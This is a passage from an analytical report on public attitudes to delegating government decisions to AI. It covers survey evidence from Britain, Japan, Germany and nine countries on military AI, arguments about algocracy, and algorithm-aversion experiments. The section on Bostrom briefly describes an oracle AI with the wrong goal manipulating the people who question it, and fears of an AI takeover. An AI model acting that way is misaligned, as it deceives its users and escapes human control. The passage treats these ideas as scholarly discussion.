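The likely reason is a floor effect, which occurs when so many people give the lowest answer that a scale can't show any further decline. Nearly four in five British respondents rejected delegation outright, which is a 1 on the scale. If one of them is moderately scared of AI and becomes terrified after reading warnings about extinction, her opposition may harden, but her answer will still be 1. The coefficient of 0.08 is an average over all respondents, and only about one in five of them could have given a lower answer.

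A rough way to allow for this is to measure each link relative to how much the answers vary. British answers varied less on delegation than on assistance (standard deviations of 0.86 and 1.21). After this adjustment, a Briton one standard deviation more scared than another supports assistance by about 0.18 standard deviations less and delegation by about 0.15 less, so most of the difference between the two links disappears. In Japan, where fewer people chose the lowest answers, the link is about the same for delegation (0.10) as for assistance (0.09). The survey is therefore not good evidence that fear matters either less or more for delegation. Researchers would learn more by asking about a decision that a fair number of people might hand over, such as approving a straightforward benefits claim.

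Differences by education are slight evidence for separation, the idea that people judge each use of AI on its merits. Compared with other people who had the same level of fear, British graduates were clearly less supportive of delegation and somewhat more supportive of assistance, though the difference on assistance could be due to chance. Japanese graduates were also less supportive of delegation. If people had a single attitude to everything called AI, a degree should have shifted support for both uses in the same direction. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar pattern among American graduates.

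These findings may not apply to benefits claims, which are assessed by unelected officials. Pickering and colleagues point out that people tend to judge AI in administration by its performance and fairness, whereas in parliament they also care about having a representative who answers to them.

### Military AI in nine countries

Between January and March 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers wanted to know whether people's general views of AI carry over to a use that most of them have never encountered, which is close to asking whether spillover occurs.

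The survey measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements. One was about unemployment and another about parties manipulating voters. The third was that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decision-making, and the fourth was that unchecked AI development "could pose existential threats to humanity". The third is close to a citizen's fear of losing perceived control, and the fourth expresses the fear that existential-risk framing promotes.

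| Country | Losing control over our lives | Existential threats | Average of all four risks | Support for all six military uses | Support for autonomous lethal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.31 | 5.65 | 5.43 | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| UK | 5.34 | 5.60 | 5.39 | 4.61 | 3.89 |
| USA | 5.27 | 5.59 | 5.30 | 4.88 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 5.19 | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.15 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.11 | 5.33 | 5.12 | 5.30 | 5.06 |
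| Finland | 4.74 | 5.54 | 5.07 | 4.79 | 4.22 |
| Italy | 5.12 | 4.85 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 4.65 |
| Germany | 5.05 | 5.03 | 4.91 | 4.83 | 4.15 |
| China | 4.20 | 4.89 | 4.56 | 5.39 | 4.98 |

Averaging the four answers about AI risk into one score hides differences in what people fear. Finland and Taiwan have nearly identical overall scores, but Finns worry more about existential threats and less about losing control over their lives than the Taiwanese do. Similarly, someone who fears extinction but is relaxed about AI making decisions can get the same score as someone with the opposite worries, or as someone who thinks only about jobs and elections. If the score predicts support for a military system, we can't tell which fear is responsible. Averaging was reasonable for Jungherr and colleagues, who wanted to measure general concern, and anyone with their data could analyse the four answers separately.

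Differences in wording also complicate comparisons between countries. The translators worked from the German questionnaire, which says that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat. The other versions say this less strongly, which may be why Germans appear less worried about extinction than their neighbours.

Within countries, among people with otherwise similar views, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite before they collected the data. The positive link also appeared when they looked only at the autonomous lethal system. The pattern between countries in the table is different, since the Chinese are the least worried and the most supportive, while the British are among the most worried and are the least supportive.

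The researchers suggest that some people may think AI is dangerous, expect hostile states to build it anyway and conclude that their own army needs it too. Alternatively, a high risk score may mean that a person thinks AI is powerful, for good as well as ill. Both ideas resemble the competence effect. Another possibility is that some people give high numbers to whatever they are asked, which would create a positive link between any two scales. People with more confidence in international rules also supported military AI more, again contrary to the researchers' prediction, and a tendency to give high numbers could explain both results.

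The best evidence on spillover in this survey comes from Jungherr and colleagues' measure of how strongly people object on moral principle to weapons that kill without human control. People who objected more were less willing to accept the autonomous lethal system. But their objection had almost no link with support for the six uses taken together, most of which leave killing to people or involve no killing. Alarm about autonomous weapons apparently did not spread to other uses. Belief in AI's benefits did carry over and was by far the strongest predictor of support (0.45 per point). This partly supports the affect heuristic, though the feeling that spread was positive.

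The survey also confirms that abstract support for "human control" means less than it seems to. Average agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control was above 6 out of 7 in the United States and in all six European countries. Yet in every country except the United Kingdom, the average rating of a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" was above the midpoint of 4. These ratings are probably a little too favourable, because many people said they could not assess the military uses (28.5% of the French said this about all six uses), and people with strong objections were more likely to give no rating at all.

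### From helper to judge

Neither survey covers ordinary decisions about citizens. Brauner and colleagues come closer, since their 71 statements about AI in ten years include both jobs it might do and catastrophes it might cause. Their German participants rated each statement for risk, usefulness and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

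| In 10 years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes political decisions | +62.8 | −31.3 | −50.2 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | +58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |
| destroys humanity | +42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| administers justice in legal matters | +64.6 | −26.0 | −43.3 |
| decides who gets an important financial loan | +42.1 | −13.4 | −32.9 |
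| decides on medical treatments | +45.9 | +5.8 | −15.1 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +20.9 | +32.3 | +16.0 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +2.3 | +29.4 | +17.6 |

The difference between assistance and delegation is clearest in medicine. Participants viewed AI that makes diagnoses favourably, but their overall judgement was 31 points lower, and negative, for AI that decides on treatment. They judged AI with power over people's jobs, loans and legal rights even more harshly. AI that makes benefits decisions would probably fall in this last group, although participants did not rate it.

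Participants also judged AI that makes political decisions more negatively than AI that destroys humanity, by seven points in the overall judgement. Each person rated a random 15 statements, so only about 230 people rated any one of them, and chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The result therefore does not show that Germans consider political decisions by AI worse than extinction.

Participants rated political decisions by AI as about 20 points riskier than the destruction of humanity. Severity can't explain this gap, because extinction would be the worse outcome, and likelihood doesn't explain it either, because participants considered both developments about equally unlikely. They may instead have rated how threatened they felt. People know what it is like to live with political decisions they dislike, whereas extinction may have seemed too remote to feel like a personal danger.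 If so, the fear of AI in government may well have a source other than the fear of extinction.

When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI governance should focus on, 45% of participants chose human control and supervision. Transparency came second with 13%, and fewer than 5% chose accountability. As in the American polls, people may have meant different things by human control.

Across the study's 71 statements, average risk and average benefit together explain about 96% of the differences in overall judgement, with benefit counting for somewhat more. This figure doesn't apply to individual opinions, because averaging over 230 people removes most of their disagreements. The three questions are also so similar that their answers were bound to move together. The figure helps explain why people prefer AI doctors to AI politicians, but it can't show whether a person who fears extinction is more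 opposed to AI politicians than her neighbour is. Even the raw data would be little help with this, because each participant rated only 15 random statements, and only about 45 would have rated both the one on extinction and the one on AI politicians.

### Does the fear cause the refusal?

Pickering and colleagues are right to make no causal claims. One reason is that "AI scares me" does not specify what is scary. Someone who strongly agrees may be thinking of extinction, losing a job, scams that imitate a relative's voice or government surveillance. In the ABC poll, extinction ranked well below hacking and job losses. The British coefficient of 0.14 covers all these fears, so extinction could account for most of it or hardly any.

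Distrust of government might also explain both answers. A person who distrusts the government may fear AI because of who will use it, and may oppose its use in parliament for the same reason. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. Pickering and colleagues compared people with equal trust in government and still found a link between fear and refusal. But they measured trust with a single seven-point question, which is imprecise, so the comparison probably removed only part of the problem. Their results also suggest that trust and attitudes to AI are hard to separate. In the UK, each extra point of trust in government went with 0.10 more support for AI assistance before they took attitudes to AI into account, and only 0.05 more afterwards.

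A general dislike of technology is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Pickering and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Someone who hates self-service tills and online banking may well say that AI scares her and that MPs should not use it, without ever having thought about superintelligence. In Brauner's survey, people who were less comfortable with new technology in general saw more risk and less benefit in AI. Causation could also run the other way, if hearing that parliament may use AI makes people more afraid of it.

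These problems suggest that the coefficients are too large, but they may instead be too small, because Pickering and colleagues compared people who see equal benefit in AI. If a frightening message makes AI seem less useful, as the affect heuristic predicts, some of its effect on support comes from that change, and their comparison leaves this part out. Jungherr and colleagues also held perceived benefit constant, so the same objection applies to their finding that people who see more risk are more supportive.

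It is unclear why fear went with less support for AI in parliament while perceived risk went with more support for AI in the army. The subject may be the reason, since enemy states can pressure a country to automate its army but not its parliament. The questions also differ. "AI scares me" describes a feeling, while agreeing that unchecked AI could threaten humanity expresses a belief, which a person can hold calmly. This difference matters for existential-risk framing because headlines about extinction changed beliefs in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but it is less clear whether they also frighten people. These surveys suggest that fear, rather than belief in the risk, goes with refusing to delegate decisions to AI.

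In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi raised belief that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe by about 7% of the scale. Suppose headlines raised agreement with "AI scares me" by the same share, or about 0.4 points. If the British coefficients are entirely causal, support for AI that helps MPs would then fall by about 0.06 points, and support for AI that replaces them by about 0.03. Even an experiment with 4,800 participants would probably not detect changes this small.

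Most research in the field could not have detected the effects of existential-risk framing. Biały and colleagues find that only about one in eight studies is a survey experiment, and that hardly any empirical work deals with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. Years of warnings might have a larger effect than five headlines. If they had raised Britons' fear of AI by two points, the same calculation would give a drop in support of 0.28 points for assistance and 0.16 for delegation. By comparison, changing the question from AI helping MPs to AI replacing them lowered British support by 0.72 points.

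## The hope for objective and fully informed policy decisions

The people who make government decisions now are also unpopular. In Chapman University's survey of American fears, corrupt officials ranked above AI's effect on politics. A machine has no career to protect and can read every document, so it might seem likely to decide more objectively than a minister or official. People who hope for this may want to delegate decisions to AI even if they also fear it.

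### What "objective" can mean

People use "objective" to mean at least three things. One is consistency, or applying the same rule to everyone. Another is disinterest, or having nothing to gain from the outcome. A third is correctness, which assumes that a right answer exists and that enough data would reveal it.

A way of deciding can be impartial, consistent or correct without being the other two. If officials tossed a coin for each benefits claim, they would be impartial, but identical claimants could get different answers. A rule that refuses everyone with foreign documents is consistent, even if a minister wrote it to win votes. A minister who wants votes may still be correct about how many nurses a hospital needs.

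In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railway companies, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps relied more and more on standardised cost-benefit calculations. Critics could check a calculation in a way they couldn't check an engineer's judgement. But somebody still had to decide what to count as a benefit, and a calculation that everyone can check may be less accurate than an expert's opinion.

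Porter argues that numbers win trust because they limit what officials can do. Such limits are a good reason to expect consistent decisions, but not correct ones. A benefits claimant can assume that software with fixed rules will treat her like her neighbour, but it may treat them both wrongly if the rules are bad.

Disinterest may be the most attractive of the three qualities. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) notes that people who imagine a robot politician often picture one that nobody can corrupt. For *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), Spain's IE University asked people in eleven countries what would most improve their belief in democracy. Europeans and Americans both put ending corruption first.

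The people who train and run software have interests, even though the software itself has none, and they can adjust a system until it gives the results they like. A corrupt minister who wants to refuse more claims currently needs many officials to cooperate, but with an automated system he may need only the few people who can change it.

### Dividing a health budget

Suppose a health authority can spend its last £10 million on either a new drug or hip operations. The drug would give 40 children with a fatal disease 20 more years of healthy life each, or 800 years in total. The operations would give 1,000 older people the equivalent of one extra healthy year each, or 1,000 in total. The authority should pay for the operations if it aims to produce as many healthy years as possible, but for the drug if it aims to help those who would otherwise lose the most.

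More information could settle the matter. An AI system that read every patient's records might find that a hip operation adds only 0.7 healthy years. The operations would then produce 700 years, and the drug would be the better choice under both aims. Many political arguments involve factual questions like this, so there is some reason to hope that a machine with more information would improve the answers.

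If the original figures are right, though, the authority can't learn which aim to adopt by collecting more data about hips or children. In *Will AI replace policymakers?*, Pérez-Ortiz, an AI researcher at University College London, makes a similar point about policy in general. She argues that social and ethical considerations are hard to turn into an equation that AI could optimise.

A defender of the machine could reply that it might simply find out what the public wants. This works if almost everyone agrees. But suppose the authority could also open a mental health clinic, and the public divides into three equal groups:

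| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Drug | Hips | Clinic |
| Group 2 | Hips | Clinic | Drug |
| Group 3 | Clinic | Drug | Hips |

Suppose two-thirds of the public prefer the drug to the hip operations, two-thirds prefer the operations to the clinic, and two-thirds prefer the clinic to the drug. Whichever option the authority chooses, two-thirds would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A machine with perfect information about everyone's wishes would therefore still need a rule for combining them, and somebody would have to choose it.

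*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) describes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's argument that AI optimises goals somebody has already set, while democratic politics includes working out what the goals should be and letting people reopen the question later.

### The case against algocracy, and the best reply

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean any system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. This is broader than the usual sense of rule by algorithms. It can include algorithms that assist officials, if the officials approve recommendations they have no real means of checking. Danaher sets aside machines seizing power as a separate subject.

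He starts from an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Some outcomes, such as less crime, seem better however a society reaches them. If one group is best at identifying these outcomes and working out how to achieve them, giving that group power would seem to make government more legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund set out this argument to reject it, because he thinks citizens are entitled to reasons they can understand. If an algorithm replaces the expert group, the argument becomes a case for algocracy, or rule by algorithm, based on the hope that the algorithm's decisions will be correct.

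Danaher objects on similar grounds. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. His example is Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. This wastes less, and the workers know roughly why the company does it, but they can't find anything without directions from the software. Danaher thinks that a similarly rough understanding is not enough when a government uses force against its citizens. If a tax system picks out likely evaders, people must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, as well as know its purpose.

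In principle, engineers could build systems that people can understand. Danaher expects this to be exceptionally difficult, because companies and governments keep their methods secret, even the makers of programs that learn from data often can't explain them, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

The best reply starts by comparing algorithms with real officials rather than ideal ones. Danaher supplies much of it himself, since he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures. Understaffed tax agencies miss connections between sets of financial records, so public services lose money. Human procedures can also be unfair. Danaher cites Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' hidden biases. Zarsky also suspects that some unease about algorithms comes from privileged people, who could rely on a biased official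 to favour them. Danaher does not fully accept Zarsky's argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful programmers may be able to reduce these biases.

Defenders can also question whether opacity matters in itself. Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that secretive government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public. In his view, algorithms are not subject to these duties in the way human rulers are, so critics need a different argument against algocracy. This weakens Danaher's objection but does not show that algocracy is legitimate. The ministers who install a system still have duties to the claimant, and she can hold them responsible for choosing one that nobody can explain.

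The strongest argument for algorithmic government may be that it can force politicians to state their aims. A health authority can currently spend a £10 million budget without saying how many hip operations are worth as much as a child's life. If it uses software to find the best allocation, someone has to specify what "best" means, and voters can argue about that definition if the government publishes it. Citizens would then choose the aims, and AI would work out how to achieve them. This advantage disappears if the software learns by imitating past decisions, because it may then copy aims that nobody stated.

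This division of labour is fairly convincing for a benefits claim, because Parliament has already decided who is entitled to what and most of the remaining work is checking facts. It is less convincing for the health budget, because people often discover what they want only when they see what they would have to give up. A voter might support producing as many healthy years as possible until she learns that 40 children would go without treatment. AI could assist her by working out the consequences of each aim, but if it sets the budget directly from her first aim, she never gets the chance to change her mind.

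### Would Europeans give parliamentary seats to an algorithm?

The best-known evidence that the public shares this hope comes from two surveys by IE University. The first polled 2,576 adults in eight countries online in January 2019. *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions" about running their country.

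The question did not mention politicians. The university introduced that comparison in its press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and the World Economic Forum repeated it in *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* A respondent could be happy for AI to make some important decisions, such as how many vaccines to order, and still want politicians to make the rest.

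In the survey published in 2021, IE University asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm that would "have access to your data to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, 16% strongly and 35% somewhat. Descriptions of the proposal became broader as the result spread. The question was about some of the seats, but the university titled its press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, and The Next Web's headline referred to replacing the whole government with AI.

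The wording probably raised support in several ways. König points out that some people may have wanted a smaller parliament regardless of who or what took the empty seats. This is especially plausible in Italy, where almost 70% of voters in a September 2020 referendum had approved cutting the number of parliamentarians by about a third, without any proposal to replace them with algorithms.

The promise to "maximise your interests" is an even bigger problem, because it assumes that the algorithm works and that it works for you. A parent of one of the 40 children would expect the £10 million to go on the drug, and a man waiting for a new hip would expect to get his operation. Both could be in favour, but the algorithm can't give both of them what they want, and the question leaves out this conflict, which is what makes politics necessary. It also leaves out mistakes and appeals, though the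 mention of access to personal data may have put some people off.

Respondents also seem to have had no "I don't know" option. When IE University offered one in the same survey, on whether Europe should side with the United States or China, 41% of Europeans chose it. Someone who had never thought about algorithms in parliament would have had to pick a side, and "somewhat in favour" may have felt like a mild answer to a pleasant-sounding offer.

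Even the claim of a majority depends on how the countries are weighted. The 51% matches a simple average of the nine European countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting them by population gives about 50%.

The two surveys used different questions and partly different countries, so they don't establish that support doubled in two years. The table shows the six countries that took part in both.

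| Country | AI makes important decisions (2019) | Algorithm gets some seats in parliament (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

Each survey had about 250 to 320 people per country, so chance could easily move any of these figures by five or six points, but it can't explain why support rose by 40 points in Spain and not at all in Britain. If the wording alone had made the difference, support should have risen everywhere. Perhaps the offer of fewer politicians appealed more in countries where people thought worse of their parliament, but the surveys did not test this.

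In another question in the 2021 survey, IE University told respondents that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans" and asked whether they would rather have a human or AI make various decisions about them. Only 30% of Europeans chose AI to approve their social welfare payments. The 51% therefore apparently includes many people who would let an algorithm help make laws but would not let one decide their benefits claim.

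The two questions aren't quite equivalent, since a parliament with some algorithms would still have human members, while the welfare question didn't offer a mix of humans and algorithms. Even so, if the 51% measures willingness to delegate, we would expect the opposite result. The result makes more sense if many respondents were expressing their opinion of politicians, or accepting an offer to have their interests maximised.

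### Which ideas of democracy go with support for AI

König avoided these problems by asking 1,115 Germans directly about six uses of AI, from routine administration to taking decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support declined as AI gained more authority, and only routine administration scored above the midpoint. For the two uses in which AI would replace or compete with politicians, only about 10% of respondents had a score of 3 (neutral) or higher. IE University, however, had reported that 46% of Germans would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm. König's result is closer to those from Britain and Japan, where people also mostly rejected AI that decides for politicians.

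König wanted to know whether support for AI depends on what people think democracy is for. He measured agreement with five ideas of democracy and compared people who were similar in age, education, political views, trust in institutions and general attitude to AI.

| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Competing views, and decisions that people can keep challenging | Lower |
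| Populism | Government that directly carries out the one true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocracy | Experts who use their knowledge to find the best policies | No clear link |
| Majoritarian relativism | Government that gives people whatever they currently want | Higher |
| Post-democracy | Professional politicians who get on with the job without bothering citizens | Higher |

Surprisingly, König found no clear link between support for technocracy and support for AI. People who want experts to find the best policy share the hope for correctness, so they should be the keenest on AI. König suggests that they may have human experts in mind. He may also have missed a weak link, because his three questions on technocracy did not fit together very well, and some versions of the measure showed a small positive association.

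Support for replacing politicians was higher among people who judge government as a customer would, by whether it delivers what they want with little effort on their part. IE University offered something similar, an algorithm that maximises your interests, so its wording may have appealed more to a wish for good service than for objective truth.

IE University's researchers explained their 2019 result differently, suggesting that people turn to AI because they have lost trust in politicians. This would fit Porter's account, in which distrust creates a demand for impersonal rules. König found only weak evidence for the researchers' explanation. People who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more open to AI that replaces politicians, but a broader measure of alienation from politics showed no clear relationship with this openness. Porter was mainly explaining why officials adopt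 numbers, so he could be right about officials even if distrustful citizens don't ask for algorithms.

Ideas of democracy made almost no difference to support for AI in administration or for AI that helps politicians. People's general optimism about AI outside politics mattered more. If existential-risk framing makes people less optimistic about AI, it might therefore reduce support for AI in the benefits system more than support for an AI politician, which most people reject anyway. König's survey can't establish this, since it measured everyone only once. It also predates ChatGPT, and Germans now have much more experience of AI on which to base their optimism or pessimism.

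### Hope and fear in the same survey

In the 2019 survey, 70% of Europeans also thought that new technologies would do more harm than good in the coming decade without appropriate controls. IE University's press release called it a "strange paradox" that people favoured AI in government while deeply fearing technology.

The totals don't show that anyone held both views. Suppose that, of 100 people surveyed, 25 favoured AI making important decisions and 70 worried about uncontrolled technology. All 25 could be among the 70 who worried, or all could be among the 30 who did not, in which case nobody would hold both views. If the two answers were unrelated, about 17 or 18 people would hold both. To measure the actual overlap, researchers need a cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each combination of answers. IE University broke down support for AI by country, sex and education,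 but did not publish a cross-tabulation with fear of technology.

Later surveys raise the same difficulty. According to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"*, which summarises IE University's 2024 survey, 34% of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, while 67% of Europeans of all ages feared that AI would manipulate elections. If young people were as fearful as Europeans overall, at least 1% of them would hold both views, since the two figures add up to 101%, and the true share could be far higher.

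In Britain and Japan, fear of AI was weakly linked to opposition to its use in politics, so many people must be both more fearful and more supportive than average. König's finding about optimism suggests the same. Hope and fear are opposed to some extent, but people can have both.

A person can hold both views without contradiction. The 70% were worried about technology without appropriate control, and someone with that worry can still welcome a system that an independent body inspects. She may also fear what other people will do with AI, such as manipulate an election, while trusting an app she has set up to follow her own opinions.

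People disappointed with their politicians can also turn to other people instead of machines. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2023* (2023) reports that 88% of Europeans hoped the European Union would play an active role in guiding technological innovation, and that they trusted it more than their own governments to regulate AI.

The hope for correctness has limits too. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90% of respondents preferred a human boss to a "flawless AI", which suggests that correct decisions were not their main concern. The university considers this a sign of growing distrust of automation where decisions involve care, judgement or responsibility. Worries about work may also have played a part, since almost half of respondents feared that AI could threaten their job or income. The question was about bosses, so the result may not apply to ministers.

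### The oracle and the sovereign

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns about badly specified goals, also draws a distinction that helps explain how one idea can produce both hope and fear. An oracle is a machine that only answers questions, while a sovereign acts in the world by itself, with a broad and open-ended mandate. Between them Bostrom places the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A health authority could ask an oracle how many healthy years each treatment would produce, whereas a sovereign would run the health service itself.

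People who hope for objective government and people who fear an AI takeover could be imagining equally intelligent machines. The first group usually imagines the machine serving aims they share, while the second imagines it serving other aims, with nobody able to interfere. The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026), by the columnist Pallavi Aiyar, describes the appeal of replacing corrupt politicians with superintelligent, incorruptible machines that never sleep, and soon afterwards the ultimate fear, that a glitch might lead such a machine to decide that humans should be decimated.

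IE University's algorithm is a modest kind of sovereign, because it would hold seats, presumably vote, and have a goal to maximise. Survey respondents found this promise attractive, but Bostrom warns about exactly this kind of goal. In his example, a machine meant to make people smile does so by paralysing their faces, and it too is maximising something that somebody thought was in their interest.

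A message about existential risk could strengthen the hope for objective and fully informed policy decisions as well as the fear of delegating them to AI. If such messages make AI seem more competent, a reader might welcome an AI that answers policy questions even if she would never accept one that governs. No published survey appears to have shown people such a message and then asked about these two roles separately.

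Bostrom is cautious about oracles, even though they seem to offer the benefits of superior intelligence safely by leaving decisions to people. An oracle with the wrong goal could choose its answers to manipulate the people who ask, and whoever owns a reliable oracle gains enormous power over everyone else. A less dramatic danger is that officials who can't follow an oracle's reasoning may just do what it recommends, like the warehouse workers who go wherever the software sends them.

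Bostrom also discusses an extreme form of the hope for fully informed decisions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving a superintelligence the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Its designers would not have to write down the right values themselves, but they would have to decide whose wishes to include. To handle disagreement, Yudkowsky proposed that the machine act only where people's better-informed wishes converge. If some people would still put the 40 children first after learning everything there is to know, and others would still choose the 1,000 hip operations, the machine would have no instruction to follow.

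## Experiments on handing government decisions to AI

People who hope a machine will decide objectively may change their minds when they see it make a mistake. Psychologists first studied this reaction with forecasts unrelated to government. More recent experiments have asked people about tax offices, benefit claims and public-sector hiring.

### Betting on a formula

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play a business school admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts about each of several real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that person later did compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group first made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone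 then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

Choosing the model would have earned people more on average than relying on themselves ($1.78 against $1.38), but those who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in the model was 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen nothing. People who had seen only their own mistakes were slightly less confident in themselves (2.47 against 2.70), but that difference could be due to chance.

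Four more studies produced similar results. In two of them, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, people estimated how US states rank by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both a human and the model make predictions. The model did better than the human for 83% of them, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

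The admissions model was not very good. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, while guessing that every student would finish exactly in the middle of the class would be off by about 25, assuming students were spread evenly across the percentiles. Losing confidence in such a model is reasonable, although people often cite these results as proof that we are irrational about machines. The participants' mistake was to prefer their own guesses, which were off by nearly 27. The airline studies are better evidence of an unreasonable reaction, because that model was off by only about four places out of 50.

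Unlike most of these participants, a benefits claimant can't choose her own judgement over the software's. The nearest comparison is the study in which 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. They bet on the model more often than people who could bet on themselves, so some of the aversion in the other studies was probably a preference for one's own judgement. The claimant is also unlikely to watch the software decide 15 claims and then learn the right answers. If she hears about its mistakes, it will probably be from the news.

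### The opposite result

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often take advice from an algorithm more seriously than the same advice from other people. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from earlier participants' guesses, and the rest read that it was the average of those guesses.

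The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0% for ignoring it to 100% for adopting it completely. People moved 45% of the way on average when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would go up to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with human advice. Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

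The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a person. Many people seem to start out fairly willing to rely on an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it make mistakes.

People favored algorithmic advice less strongly when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, or when they had forecasting experience. National security professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than the general public did, which made their estimates less accurate. Experienced officials in a benefits office might therefore resist the software more than claimants do, at least while the officials have time to look at each case.

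### When people prefer which

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combines earlier studies to try to reconcile these findings. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, it covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task didn't seem to need attention to the individual. If either condition was missing, they preferred the human. For example, they were happy for AI to predict a product's sales but not to diagnose skin cancer, even though AI is at least as good as a doctor at this.

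Whether a benefits claim meets the second condition depends on who judges it. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees sorting CVs as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal. An official could similarly see a claim as arithmetic, while the claimant knows that her hours change every week and her landlord won't put anything in writing. She may reject the software because she thinks it will miss these details, even if she has no fear of AI.

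The average aversion to AI is small. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found that responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations more negative than responses in the comparison groups. This means the average person in an AI group is more negative than about 58% of people in the comparison group; with no difference, the figure would be 50%. Reactions were worse to robots than to plain algorithms, and worse in areas such as transport and public safety than in business.

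Over two decades of experiments, responses to AI became less negative, and in the most recent years aversion was close to zero. Public warnings about extinction became much louder in the same period. If those warnings had strongly reduced people's willingness to use AI for ordinary tasks, aversion should have grown. This is evidence against a strong spillover from existential-risk framing to everyday uses of AI, but it isn't decisive. Judgements of how well AI performs improved most, and AI did get better, so its progress could have hidden some negative effect of the warnings. Participants were also mostly judging products and services they were free to refuse, while a benefits claimant can't refuse a system if it is the only one the office uses.

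Control may matter as much as accuracy. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) puts agency and control first among the internal factors it discusses, ahead of moral or emotional qualms. In three further studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, a claimant might accept the system if she could correct the facts before the software decides, though this would do nothing about a superintelligence.

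### Citizens as the employer

Wuttke and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on handing government decisions to AI. A favourable description of an AI benefits office raised participants' trust in government and also their sense of losing control. The researchers had a theory about why AI in government might worry people and registered their main predictions before collecting the data.

The experiments start from principal-agent theory. When a homeowner hires a builder, she is the principal and he is her agent. She can't watch all of his work, and he may prefer to finish quickly and cheaply. She can protect herself by inspecting the work, withholding payment or hiring someone else. In a democracy, citizens are the ultimate principals. They delegate decisions to politicians, who delegate them to officials, and now officials may delegate some of them to software.

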